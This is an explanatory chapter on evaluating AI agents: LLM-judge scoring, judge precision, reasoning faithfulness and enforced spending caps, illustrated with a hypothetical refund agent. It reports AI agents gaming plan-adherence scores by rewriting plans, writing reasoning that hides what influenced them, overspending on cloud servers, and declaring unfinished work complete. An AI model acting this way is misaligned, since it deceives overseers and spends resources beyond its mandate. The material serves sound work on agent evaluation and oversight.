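Someone scoring the run by hand with Jia and colleagues' criteria would probably give it 3 points on five of the seven measures, because the customer has the money, the plan was sensible, and the agent chose suitable tools, used them properly and repeated nothing. A strict judge might deduct a point from Tool Calling if it treated the date as a misreading of the order lookup.

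Plan Adherence would get 1 or 2. A 3 requires the agent to give an explicit reason for any step it skips, and a 0 is for runs that omit several steps. Logical Consistency would also get 1 or 2, because the agent stated a date without support and left an item on its own list unfinished. The criteria describe 3 and 0 in detail but 1 and 2 only loosely, so two careful evaluators could easily differ by a point. For this reason, Jia and colleagues merged 1 and 2 into a single middle score when they compared their judges with people.

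These scores don't reflect how serious the lapse was. If the shop's rules required the identity check, the shop would have to count a skipped check separately, as it does for breaches of the refund limit.

### Matching steps or asking a judge

The oldest way to check an agent's path is to list the expected tool calls and compare them with the actual ones. *AI Agent Evaluation Metrics*, a guide to the DeepEval evaluation library, describes several levels of strictness. By default, a call counts as correct if the tool's name matches. Testers can also require the inputs, outputs or order to match, or require the two lists to be identical.

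The guide defines the score as the number of correctly used tools divided by the number of tools the agent called. In the kettle run, the agent called three tools, all expected, so it would score 3 out of 3 even though it never called the identity tool. It would fail if the tester required the tools called to match the expected list exactly.

A strict list causes the opposite problem. It would fail an agent that opened the refund policy before looking up the order, even though the customer wouldn't notice any difference. It would also fail an agent that skipped the code because the customer had already logged in. Jia and colleagues cite research on web agents in which fixed rules underestimated success, while LLM judges overestimated it. A reference list also measures agreement with the tester's plan, which may differ from the agent's stated plan.

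Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, use a more flexible formula. They studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a scaffold for coding agents, whose instructions usually include a plan with four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and validate the fix. Software labels each action with a phase and then computes three fractions:

- Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur at all.
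- Order is the largest number of planned phases whose first occurrences are in the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases.
- Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of all phases, planned or unplanned.

The compliance score is their geometric mean:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

The table applies this formula to the five steps of the refund plan.

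| Departure from the plan | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent skips the identity check | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.86 |
| The agent skips the message to the customer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.86 |
| The agent checks identity after paying | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.93 |
| The agent opens the policy before looking up the order | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.93 |

The last two rows get the same score, even though checking identity after the payment is useless and opening the policy early is harmless. The formula weights every step equally and cannot represent that one step must come before another. It is useful for describing how agents behave over thousands of runs, but a pass mark of 0.85 would let through an agent that never checks anyone's identity.

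An LLM judge can account for such differences because it reads the plan and the actions together. DeepEval's *Plan Adherence* describes a metric in which a language model extracts the task and the plan from the trace, then scores how well the agent's steps match them. In another mode, a specialised judge model called Jev checks three things: whether the agent carried out every planned step in order, whether it did anything outside the plan, and how strictly it followed the plan overall. The first counts twice as much as each of the others. Suppose Jev found that the kettle run missed a step, included no unplanned actions and showed "strong adherence". If "strong adherence" were worth 0.75, the run would score about 0.44, just under the default pass mark of 0.5.

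The same trace can score 1, 0.86 or 0.44, or fail, depending on the scoring method. An auditor can learn little from a plan-adherence score unless the method is reported with it.

Even people find it difficult to judge whether an agent followed its plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) used a program that passes a run only if the agent carried out every checkable step of its plan in the stated order, with extra actions allowed in between. They also asked two people to assess 100 of the same runs, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.35 between the two people, and 0.31 and 0.34 between the program and each of them. The program therefore agreed with each person about as much as they agreed with each other, which is a low standard.

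Liu and colleagues found much higher agreement when two of them labelled 320 actions by phase. Their agreement with each other and with the software was 0.99 on a similar scale. The tasks aren't directly comparable, since labelling one action is easier than assessing a whole run. But the gap suggests that much of the disagreement comes from free-text plans, where it may be unclear what counts as completing a step. The shop could reduce this disagreement by having the agent build its plan from a fixed list of named steps, each tied to a tool.

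### Plans that change, plans that are bad and plans nobody can see

A good agent sometimes needs to change its plan. If the service that sends the codes is down, for example, the agent should revise its plan, perhaps by passing the case to a colleague. Under Jia and colleagues' criteria, it can still get full marks if it explicitly gives a reason outside its control and then follows the revised plan exactly. The judge compares each action with the plan in force at the time.

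This rule is reasonable, but an agent that rewrites its plan before every action will always adhere to its plan. It could revise the plan to "skip the identity check, since the customer seems genuine", pay the refund and get 3 points. The Plan Quality judge is supposed to penalize unjustified revisions, so testers should read the two scores together. They should also count the revisions and record which steps the agent removed. If the identity check is mandatory, the agent should not be able to remove it from the plan.

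An agent that follows a bad plan well also gets full marks for adherence. If the agent had never planned to confirm the customer's identity, it would have scored 3 for the same actions. Scoring the plan as well would help, but current judges are poor at predicting whether a plan will work. Oota and colleagues had one model score plans for household tasks in a simulated environment, and the scores hardly correlated with success on individual tasks (at most 0.18, where 1 is a perfect correlation). With Qwen3.6, the planning method with the lowest average plan score, 1.94 out of 3, had the highest success rate, 79 per cent. That method tries several plans and keeps the best result, which may explain why it succeeds with mediocre plans.

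Following the plan isn't a reliable sign of success either. Liu and colleagues tested four models, and for two of them, successful runs followed the standard plan significantly more closely than failed runs did. For GPT-5 mini, failed runs followed it slightly more closely, though the difference could be due to chance. This model skipped reproducing the bug on easy tasks and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. An incomplete plan could do more harm than no plan. A few tasks were solved only without a plan, usually because the plan required a test that the model wrote incorrectly and then spent the run trying to satisfy.

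When a trace contains no plan, the score depends on a convention that few readers will know about. DeepEval's *Plan Quality* and adherence metrics both give 1, the maximum, if they find no plan. According to the documentation, an unexpected perfect score usually means that the trace doesn't expose the agent's planning. Jia and colleagues leave out the plan judges for agents without visible plans, but one of their Plan Quality prompts, which they refined automatically to make its scores more consistent, gives 0 when there is no plan.

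The choice can change the average substantially. Suppose 40 of 100 runs contain no plan and the other 60 score 0.7 on average. The overall average is 0.82 if missing plans count as 1, 0.70 if the tester leaves them out and 0.42 if they count as 0. Under DeepEval's convention, an operator could raise the score by hiding more plans. The tester should exclude runs without a plan from the average and report their share separately. If the shop's rules require a plan in every trace, those runs fail that requirement, and a simple program can count them.

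### The test on TRAIL

Jia and colleagues used *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) to test how well their judges detect errors. TRAIL contains 148 traces from agents that answered research questions or repaired software. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging marked 841 errors in the traces, noted the step where each occurred, and classified each as an error of reasoning, planning or system execution. A trace took 30 to 40 minutes to annotate. About 42 per cent of the errors were wrong formats or ignored instructions, so a judge can do fairly well on TRAIL by detecting those.

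Language models did badly on it at first. The best one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 per cent on a strict measure that required models to identify both the kind of error and its location correctly. The length of the traces was part of the difficulty. The research traces averaged more than 250,000 tokens, and the software traces were too long for three of the eight models to process.

Jia and colleagues shortened the traces by removing repeated messages. They used half of the 117 research traces, whose questions come from the GAIA benchmark, to develop the judges and the other half to test them. The test half had 59 traces with 281 marked errors. They published results for six judges, leaving out Goal Fulfillment. All six ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025.

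| | Errors found | Errors located at the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Six specialised judges together | 267 of 281 (95%) | 241 of 281 (86%) |
| One general judge with a description of the agent | 154 of 281 (55%) | 138 of 281 (49%) |
| One general judge without it | 151 of 281 (54%) | 87 of 281 (31%) |

These figures aren't comparable with the 11 per cent in the original TRAIL test, because here people decided whether a judge's comments had identified the error, and the judge didn't have to name the error's category. The table also somewhat favours the specialised judges. Six judges have six chances to detect an error, and their prompts contained examples from the development half, while the general judge received at most a description of the agent. Jia and colleagues plausibly attribute the gain to the division of labour, but a fairer comparison would have used six runs of the general judge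 with the same examples.

Customising the prompt helps the judge find more errors. In a later comparison, in which a language model did the grading, the Logical Consistency judge found 58 per cent of the relevant errors with the general prompt alone, 84 per cent with custom instructions, and 89 per cent with a prompt that software had optimised on examples. A company that uses a judge without adapting it should expect results closer to 58 per cent.

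### Precision, recall and the cost of a false accusation

Two numbers describe how far to trust a judge. Recall is the share of real errors that it finds. Precision is the share of its findings that are correct. On the test traces, the results for the two measures were:

| | Plan Adherence | Logical Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant errors in the test set | 65 | 140 |
| Recall | 0.89 | 0.83 |
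| Precision | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Same score as a person, on three levels | 86% | 88% |
| Cohen's kappa with people | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Agreement across five repeated scorings (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.83 | 0.73 |

The Plan Adherence judge missed few departures from a plan, but almost half of those it reported were wrong according to the human annotations. If the shop uses the findings to decide which traces a colleague should read, a wrong finding wastes some of the colleague's time. A wrong finding does much more harm if it triggers a sanction. If the shop suspended its agent or withheld payment from the supplier every time the judge reported a departure, almost half of those decisions would be based on a wrong finding.

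Jia and colleagues reply that the TRAIL annotations are incomplete. While reviewing the results, they found that the judges had reported real errors that the annotators missed. They argue that the true precision is probably higher than measured because these reports were counted as false positives.

The published figures don't fit this explanation well. For Plan Adherence, a recall of 0.892 on 65 errors means 58 correct findings, and a precision of 0.523 then means 53 wrong ones. The paper also reports an accuracy of 0.787. These numbers agree only if the calculation covers the 281 annotated errors and nothing else:

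(58 correct findings + 163 errors correctly left to other judges) ÷ 281 = 0.787.

The figures for Logical Consistency work out the same way, so the 53 "wrong" findings must be annotated errors that people had assigned to a different measure, such as Tool Calling. The calculation would exclude both new errors that the annotators had missed and false alarms about steps where nothing was wrong. The precision figure therefore measures how well a judge keeps to the errors its own measure covers. It doesn't show how often the judge would report errors by an agent that had done everything right.

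The judge's agreement with people is encouraging for Plan Adherence. For Logical Consistency, the raw agreement of 88 per cent overstates how well the judge matches people. The kappa is only 0.52, probably because most traces got the same middle score and two evaluators would often agree by chance. The judge also missed about 41 per cent of the low-impact consistency errors, but only 5 per cent of the high-impact ones.

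Agreement across repeated scorings measures how consistently a judge scores the same trace. It doesn't measure whether the agent behaves the same way on each attempt or whether the score is right, since a judge can make the same mistake five times. Plan Quality was the least stable of the six, at 0.63, but automatically refining its prompt raised this to 0.81.

Most of the researchers work for Snowflake, a data company that sells its own agent and tested two of the judges on it, so they had an interest in a good result. They have published their prompts and plan to release the relabelled traces, which lets others repeat the test. In the trial on Snowflake's agent, the Logical Consistency judge gave the same score as people on 76 per cent of traces with Claude Sonnet 4, but on only 29 per cent with GPT-4.1. The trial had just 17 traces, but a difference that large is reason enough to validate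 a judge again whenever its underlying model changes.

### Validating a judge with planted errors

The shop can measure the missing false-alarm rate itself. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes a method that damages a correct trace in a known way, for example by removing an intermediate step. Because the tester made the damage, nobody has to annotate it. The paper also lists typical faults of judges that compare traces. These judges may prefer the longer trace even if the extra steps add nothing, and they may overlook calls that have wrong inputs or use tools that don't exist.

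Suppose staff confirm that 250 refund traces are sound. The tester removes the identity check from 50 of them and leaves the other 200 unchanged. The judge reports 45 of the damaged traces and 10 of the sound ones, so it finds 90 per cent of the omissions and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of sound runs. That looks good, but its value depends on how often the agent really skips the check. If it does so in 2 per cent of fifty thousand monthly runs, the results would be:

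| | Runs | Reported by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check skipped | 1,000 | 900 |
| Identity check done | 49,000 | 2,450 |

Only 900 of 3,350 reports, or 27 per cent, would be correct. As the agent improves and lapses become rarer, a growing share of the reports will be false, even if the judge stays the same.

Planted errors can be easier for the judge to detect than real ones. If the tester deletes the identity check but a later message still thanks the customer for entering the code, the judge can detect the omission from the contradiction. The tester should remove such traces and include some real errors that staff have found.

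*C2-Faith* (2026) tested judges on written chains of reasoning in which steps had been deleted or replaced with ones that didn't follow. The judges systematically overrated reasoning with missing steps, and they were much worse at locating a faulty step than at detecting that there was one. Jia and colleagues' results show a similar gap for Logical Consistency, where the judge detected 83 per cent of the errors but located only 72 per cent.

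### What written reasoning can and cannot reveal

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model actually arrived at its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the request influences the answer through the written text. If the request also influences the answer directly, the text may look convincing without showing what produced the answer.

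A common test is to slip a misleading hint into an exam question. If the model's answer follows the hint, researchers check whether its stated reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises the evidence, including a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that used a hint mentioned it less than 20 per cent of the time. The stated reasoning of models trained to reason at length is more faithful than that of other models, but still far from reliable.

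The results also vary greatly between models. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which one of 12 open-weight models had followed a misleading hint. The private reasoning and the visible answer diverged in 55 per cent of them, ranging from 20 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B to 95 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash. A judge that reads only the final message may therefore reach a different verdict from one that also reads the reasoning. Reading both doesn't solve the problem, because reasoning can appear faithful and still omit key factors, as *Lie to Me* (2026) points out.

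Most of these experiments used exam questions, which a model can often answer without writing out its reasoning. An agent that has to combine several tool results may depend more on its written reasoning, so the percentages don't apply directly to an agent handling refunds. But they are high enough that the shop shouldn't treat an agent's explanation as a record of why it acted.

Suppose a customer whose kettle arrived 45 days ago mentions being a friend of the shop's owner. The agent pays the refund and writes that the damage was severe. A judge can establish that the payment breaks the 30-day limit, that no tool result describes the damage as severe, and that the agent's reasoning doesn't mention the owner. It can't determine whether the friendship influenced the decision.

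The shop could find out by running the request 50 times with the remark about the owner and 50 times without it. If the agent pays in 30 runs with the remark and in 5 without it, the remark had an effect, whatever the agent wrote. This test uses only the agent's actions, so it works even when the supplier hides the reasoning.

Written reasoning is still worth keeping and reading. If an agent writes that it will skip the identity check because the customer is in a hurry, the shop has good grounds to investigate. But the absence of such an admission proves very little. When an agent is rewarded for reasoning that looks consistent, the judge can score only the text it sees, so a tidy explanation written after the decision may get the same 3 points as a true one.

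### What the scores can support

A judge's score and a coded check can have the same name and deserve very different levels of trust. For the refund agent, the evidence supports roughly these uses:

| Measurement | Reasonable use | What it cannot yet justify alone |
|---|---|---|
| Plan adherence, scored by a judge | Choosing traces for human review; finding steps that the agent often skips | Suspending the agent or penalising its supplier |
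| Plan adherence, as a coded check for one named step | Blocking a payment or a release | A claim that the plan was sensible |
| Logical consistency, scored by a judge | Choosing messages for human review; comparing two versions of the agent | A claim that the outputs are correct, or that the stated reasons are the real ones |
| Logical consistency, as a coded comparison of dates and amounts with tool results | Holding back a message with an unsupported figure | A claim that the message is complete or fair |
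| Plan quality, scored by a judge | Discussing plans during development | A prediction that the agent will succeed |

Before a judge's report leads to a serious decision, a person should open the trace at the step the judge cites and check that the error is real. This is quick if the location is right, and the share of reports confirmed gives a running estimate of the judge's precision. To find missed errors, the organization should also have someone read a random sample of traces that the judge passed.

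The shop can avoid the measurement problem for steps that must always happen by enforcing them. Oota and colleagues compared agents that received their plan as text with agents whose scaffold implemented the plan's structure in code. Agents given the text followed the plan in only 12 to 45 per cent of runs on three of the four benchmarks, and they almost never followed plans of more than seven steps on the household tasks. DeepSeek-V4's success rate on those tasks rose from 48 to 84 per cent with a scaffold that divided the plan into subgoals and assigned them one by one.

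A simpler check is enough for the refund agent. Its refund tool, which already enforces the 200-euro limit, can also block payment until the identity tool has reported a correct code for that order. Software can fill in the order date in the final message, just as it can fill in the refunded amount.

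## Measuring resource use and setting limits

An agent that follows its plan and pays the right refund may still use more money or time than the task is worth. Resource efficiency, the last of the four metrics, is harder to measure than it looks. Computers count most of it automatically, but the counts often disagree.

### What to count

A tester can count money, tokens, elapsed time, tool calls and the time people spend reviewing the agent's work. Two agents can use the same number of tokens but cost very different amounts, because model suppliers charge different prices. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models, among which Claude Opus 4.1 cost 15 dollars per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents. Prices also change quickly. OpenAI had by then cut the price of its o3 model by 80 per cent since releasing it.

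Cached tokens complicate the conversion further because they cost less. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, calculate the cost of a model call as

*C* = (*I* − *R* − *W*) × *p*(*I*) + *R* × *p*(*R*) + *W* × *p*(*W*) + *O* × *p*(*O*),

where *I* is all input tokens, *R* those read from the cache, *W* those written to it, *O* the output tokens, and each *p* the price of that kind of token. Suppose a call has 10,000 input tokens, 9,000 of them read from the cache, and 500 output tokens. At invented prices of 3 dollars per million for new input, 0.30 for cached input and 15 for output, it costs 1.3 cents. Software that charges the cached tokens at both the full and the reduced price would report 4 cents.

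Errors like this have reached published results. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated the costs of 333 runs on the leaderboard that Kapoor and colleagues maintain at Princeton, where a run is one agent's attempt at a whole benchmark. The typical figure was right, but one run listed at $489 had cost about $42, apparently because the software counted cached tokens twice. Other figures were five times too high at current prices because they used o3's old prices. Testers should therefore keep token counts by type and the prices used. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) warns that token counts from different scaffolds aren't fully comparable.

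The number of steps an agent takes is a poor measure of its token use. In *Proof of Time* (2026), raising an agent's message limit from 15 to 30 or 50 often increased its token use more than proportionally, as expected when the model rereads a growing conversation at every step. Elapsed time may not track either, because some models are slow and some tools make the agent wait. Kapoor and colleagues distrust their own timings because they ran hundreds of tests in parallel, and providers' rate limits caused delays that an ordinary user might not experience.

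Human time is easy to leave out of an agent's cost because it appears on a different budget. Suppose the refund agent's model fees average 6 cents a run, and one run in ten needs a three-minute review by a colleague whose time costs 30 euros an hour. Each review costs 1.50 euros, or 15 cents when spread over all runs, so human review costs more than twice as much as the model.

### Cost per successful task

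The cost of a run is of little use without the success rate. The cost per success is the total cost of all runs, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes. An agent that costs 0.50 dollars a run and succeeds 80 per cent of the time costs 0.625 dollars per success. One that costs 0.30 dollars a run and succeeds 40 per cent of the time costs 0.75 dollars per success. The second agent would have to succeed in more than 48 per cent of runs to cost less per success than the first.

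This calculation counts only the model's fees as the cost of a failure. If a person has to finish each failed task at a cost of 2 dollars, the first agent costs 0.90 dollars per request and the second costs 1.50, so the gap becomes much wider. The result also depends on what counts as a success, and an operator that includes corrupt successes will make the agent look better than it is.

The total needs to include failed runs because they are often the expensive ones. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 software problems. The models generally used more tokens on the problems that all of them failed than on those that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about two million for Kimi-K2. The researchers suggest that models can't reliably recognise when a task is beyond them.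 The most expensive runs also contained many repeated views and edits of the same file, which a simple program can detect during a run.

### AgencyBench's efficiency formulas

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AgencyBench*, tested nine models on 32 long scenarios, such as building a board game in stages. When a model scored below 60 per cent on a task, a simulated user explained what was missing and the model tried again. They define two measures:

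attempt efficiency = average score ÷ average number of attempts

token efficiency = average score ÷ average tokens per scenario.

The table gives results for four of the models, with tokens in millions and both efficiencies calculated from the published averages.

| | Score (%) | Attempts | Tokens | Hours | Attempt efficiency | Token efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56.5 | 1.46 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 39 | 17 |
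| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 46.4 | 1.49 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 31 | 11 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 44.3 | 1.55 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 29 | 37 |
| Qwen-3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 27.0 | 1.79 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 15 | 23 |

Of the nine agents, GPT-5.2 had the highest attempt efficiency and Grok the highest token efficiency. Attempt efficiency adds little to the score here because the number of attempts hardly varies. Token efficiency adds more, but it can mislead a buyer. Qwen had the lowest score but beat GPT-5.2 on token efficiency because it used few tokens. An agent that gives up early can look efficient, so an operator should first exclude agents that complete too few tasks and compare efficiency only among the rest. Qwen also took more than four times as long as Grok while using about the same number of tokens.

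### Paying more for accuracy

A buyer can avoid the problem with ratios by plotting accuracy against cost. The agents worth considering are those on the Pareto frontier, which excludes any agent if a cheaper one is at least as accurate. Kapoor and colleagues drew these frontiers for nine benchmarks after 21,730 agent runs that cost about $40,000. The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one benchmark. On a benchmark of website tasks, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and another cost $171, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Setting a model to reason for longer did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

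The choice of unit also changes which models are on the frontier. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when the researchers counted tokens, but for only one when they counted dollars.

Many differences along these frontiers may be due to chance. Srinivasan and Menzies compared agents on a frontier with the next more expensive one, and in 27 of 35 comparisons the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. On a set of 48 software tasks, the most accurate agent cost $171 to run, while another cost $34 and solved seven fewer tasks. The test was too small to show whether the two agents really differ in accuracy. A company choosing between them could run both on more of its own tasks before paying five times as much.

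### Why a score needs its budget

An agent's score also depends on how many tokens it may use. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave models far more tokens than usual and recorded when each run first reached its best answer, which shows how many runs would have succeeded under any smaller budget. The table shows the average gain from exceeding the largest budget in common use.

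| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

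The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25 per cent. Tight budgets cut off the longest tasks first. For example, no model could complete a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours with fewer than 30 million tokens.

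In its cyber tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds 5 points, going from 1 to 2 million tokens uses an extra 1 million tokens per attempt, but the same gain from 16 to 32 million uses an extra 16 million.

These curves probably overstate what a deployed agent would gain. McFadyen and colleagues let the model answer repeatedly and counted a run as successful if any answer was correct. In some tests, they also told the model whether each answer was right. A refund agent gets neither repeated attempts nor this feedback.

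A larger budget also helps some models much more than others. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 32.3 per cent of tasks in all three attempts on a low reasoning budget and 55.9 per cent on a high one, while GPT-5.4 rose only from 57.8 to 60.2 per cent. An agent that keeps reaching its limit may not need a higher one. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that regularly ran out of tokens but improved very little on one cyber benchmark when given many more.

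A score should therefore be reported with the token, time and step limits the agent was tested under. If the shop tests its agent without a cap and then deploys it with one, the test will overstate how many customers the agent can serve. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a low limit is the greater risk, since the agent may fail only because it runs out of tokens.

### Averages and guarantees

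Efficiency figures summarize past runs, so they can't rule out excessive resource use in future ones. The refund agent could average 6 cents over 1,000 test runs and still spend thousands of euros in the next one if it gets into a loop that the tests never triggered. A limit guarantees that future runs stay within a set amount, provided that software outside the agent enforces it.

InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 that the network engineer Lan Tian documented. An operator gave an agent full access to an Amazon cloud account and asked it to scan a small hobbyist network called DN42. The agent rented five very large servers, then repeated its set-up procedure several times, duplicating them. The operator noticed a day later, when Amazon charged their card $6,531. The hobbyists estimated that a $5-a-month server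 could have done the job. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894.

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives a second-hand account of a larger loss reported by Google Cloud and Mandiant. According to this account, a financial company's agent found a corrupted value in a ledger and kept trying to correct it, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and running up about $50,000 in charges. No attacker was involved in either case.

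Alerts would have been a weak defence. InfoQ notes that Amazon's billing data can be up to 24 hours old, so even an automatic action tied to a budget may come after the money has been spent. Amazon's activity log records the start of a server within minutes, and a permission that allows only small servers immediately blocks a request for a larger one. Model suppliers offer both alerts and limits, and customers can confuse them. Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026) explains that OpenAI's spend alerts leave an agent running, while a separate hard limit makes its requests fail. An automatic top-up does the opposite of a limit by letting spending continue. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*, describes a software executive whose weekend coding session led to 1,000 dollars in charges on a card set to renew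 automatically.

### Setting a cap from measured runs

To set a cap, the shop first needs to know what runs cost with almost no limits. All the numbers in this example are invented. The shop gives its agent 1,000 requests drawn at random from past ones, with a temporary cap of 2 euros in model fees per request.

| Cost of the run | Runs | Successes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 euros | 700 | 665 | 21.00 euros |
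| 0.05 to 0.10 | 200 | 178 | 14.00 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 60 | 42 | 8.40 |
| 0.20 to 0.50 | 25 | 9 | 7.50 |
| 0.50 to 2.00 | 15 | 2 | 18.00 |
| All runs | 1,000 | 896 | 68.90 |

The 15 most expensive runs account for about a quarter of the cost and produce two successes. The shop can test lower caps on these finished runs. Any run that cost more than the cap would have stopped there, so the shop counts it as a failure that cost the capped amount.

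| Cap per request | Runs stopped | Successes lost | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 euros | 100 | 53 | 45.00 euros | 5.3 cents |
| 0.20 | 40 | 11 | 51.40 | 5.8 |
| 0.50 | 15 | 2 | 58.40 | 6.5 |
| 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 68.90 | 7.7 |

The shop chooses a cap of 0.50 euros. The lowest cap, 0.20 euros, gives the lowest cost per success, but a colleague has to handle each task the agent fails to complete, at 1.50 euros per task. Raising the cap from 0.20 to 0.50 euros costs 7 euros more, but the agent completes nine more tasks, which saves 13.50 euros of the colleague's time. Raising it further to 2 euros costs another 10.50 euros and saves only 3 euros more of that time.

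*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses the same method on security agents and shows that a spending cap can reduce the number of tasks they solve. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 18.8 percentage points more tasks when it could spend more than $0.80 per task. A cap that is too low can also waste nearly all the resources used under it. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent limited to 115,000 output tokens completed 1 of 48 construction tasks because it usually ran out of tokens before writing anything. With twice the budget, it completed 32 of 62, and the energy used per solved task fell to an eighth or less.

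The sample has to include difficult requests. Srinivasan and Menzies found that testing only medium-difficulty tasks underestimated the cost of a full software benchmark by about 20 per cent. The agent's own estimate can't replace measured runs. The models that Bai and colleagues tested consistently underestimated their token use, and their predictions correlated only weakly to moderately with the actual figures (at most 0.39). Costs also vary between runs of the same request, so the shop should repeat the test with the chosen cap in force before relying on that cap.

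The cap per request doesn't limit a day's spending unless something also limits the number of requests. At fifty thousand runs a month, the shop handles about 1,700 a day, which would normally cost about 100 euros. If its software accepts up to 3,000 requests a day, the worst case is

3,000 × 0.50 = 1,500 euros.

The shop decides this is too much and adds a daily cap of 300 euros. It also limits each customer's share, because one person sending hundreds of messages could otherwise use up the day's budget and leave everyone else without service.

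### Enforcing the cap outside the agent

An agent can exceed a spending cap written only in its instructions, just as it can exceed a refund limit written there. Improvado, a marketing-data company, had relied on a written instruction while one of its systems spent about $278 a day. Removing the access key from the system's configuration cut the daily cost to under $2 overnight. In the power-electronics experiment, the agent completed all four test runs when the software allowed 230,000 tokens, although the limit in the task description was still 115,000, so the enforced budget was the one that mattered.

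The shop therefore keeps its access key for the model supplier in a gateway, a small program that every model call must pass through. Before each call, the gateway calculates the maximum cost from the prompt length and the maximum answer length. It sets that amount aside, or refuses the call if too little of the budget remains. If it didn't set the money aside, several runs could each start a call using the same last euro. If the gateway checked the budget only after each call, every run in progress could exceed the cap by one call. With 20 runs at once and calls of up to 5 cents, that would add at most 1 euro to the day's total.

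The gateway counts spending per customer request, so restarting the agent or handing work to a second agent doesn't reset the budget. The supplier also enforces a hard limit, somewhat above the shop's own, in case the gateway fails. The shop tests this setup by setting the cap to one cent and confirming that the next call fails. The test should also show that the scaffold doesn't treat the refusal as a temporary fault and retry forever.

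### When the money runs out halfway

A cap can stop a task at an awkward point. If the refund agent stops before it pays, nothing has changed and a colleague can take over. If it stops after paying but before sending the final message, the customer has the money but doesn't know it, and a colleague who sees an unfinished case may pay again.

The shop can let the agent start a payment only if enough budget remains to finish the conversation. If the agent still stops early, ordinary software checks the ledger, sends the customer a standard message about any refund and passes the case, with the trace, to an employee. The refund tool blocks a second refund on the same order, whoever requests it. When calculating the completion rate, the shop counts a run that reached the cap as a failure unless the agent had already finished the job.

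Telling an agent how much budget remains can help it stop in time, as it did in the power-electronics experiment. But some agents manage a budget badly even when they have plenty left. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens to process large collections of data. One agent overlooked a warning that a tool had shortened its output, answered 49 items out of millions and declared the task complete with nearly the whole budget unused. Others ran out of tokens, and some of those did much better when the researchers let them continue.

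For expensive tasks, extending the budget of a promising run may be worthwhile. Ramp Labs tested whether a separate model could decide when to grant extensions to coding agents that had reached their limit. An extension scored 1 if the agent then succeeded and 0 if it failed, while a refusal always scored one half, so the model should approve only if success was more likely than not. A real operator would replace one half with the cost of the extension divided by the value of a finished task. The agent that would receive the extra budget should not decide whether to grant it.

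### Spending, tools and permissions

A cap on model fees doesn't limit what the agent spends through its tools. In the DN42 case, the 6,531 dollars went to servers, so a token limit might have made little difference. For the refund agent, a single refund of 200 euros equals the model fees for more than 3,000 requests. If the agent made one such refund in each of 3,000 runs in a day, it would lose the shop 600,000 euros while staying within both the model budget and the limit per order.

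So the shop combines several limits. In this example, it normally makes about 400 refunds a day, averaging 50 euros each, and it limits the daily total to twice the usual amount.

| Limit | Value | Where it applies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fees per request | 0.50 euros | Gateway | A flood of requests |
| Model fees per day | 300 euros | Gateway | Payments through tools |
| Unapproved refunds per order | 200 euros | Refund tool | Small refunds on many orders |
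| All refunds by the agent per day | 40,000 euros | Payment system | Wrong refunds within the total |
| Permissions | Look up orders, read the policy, check identity, issue refunds | The agent's login | Misuse of a permitted tool |

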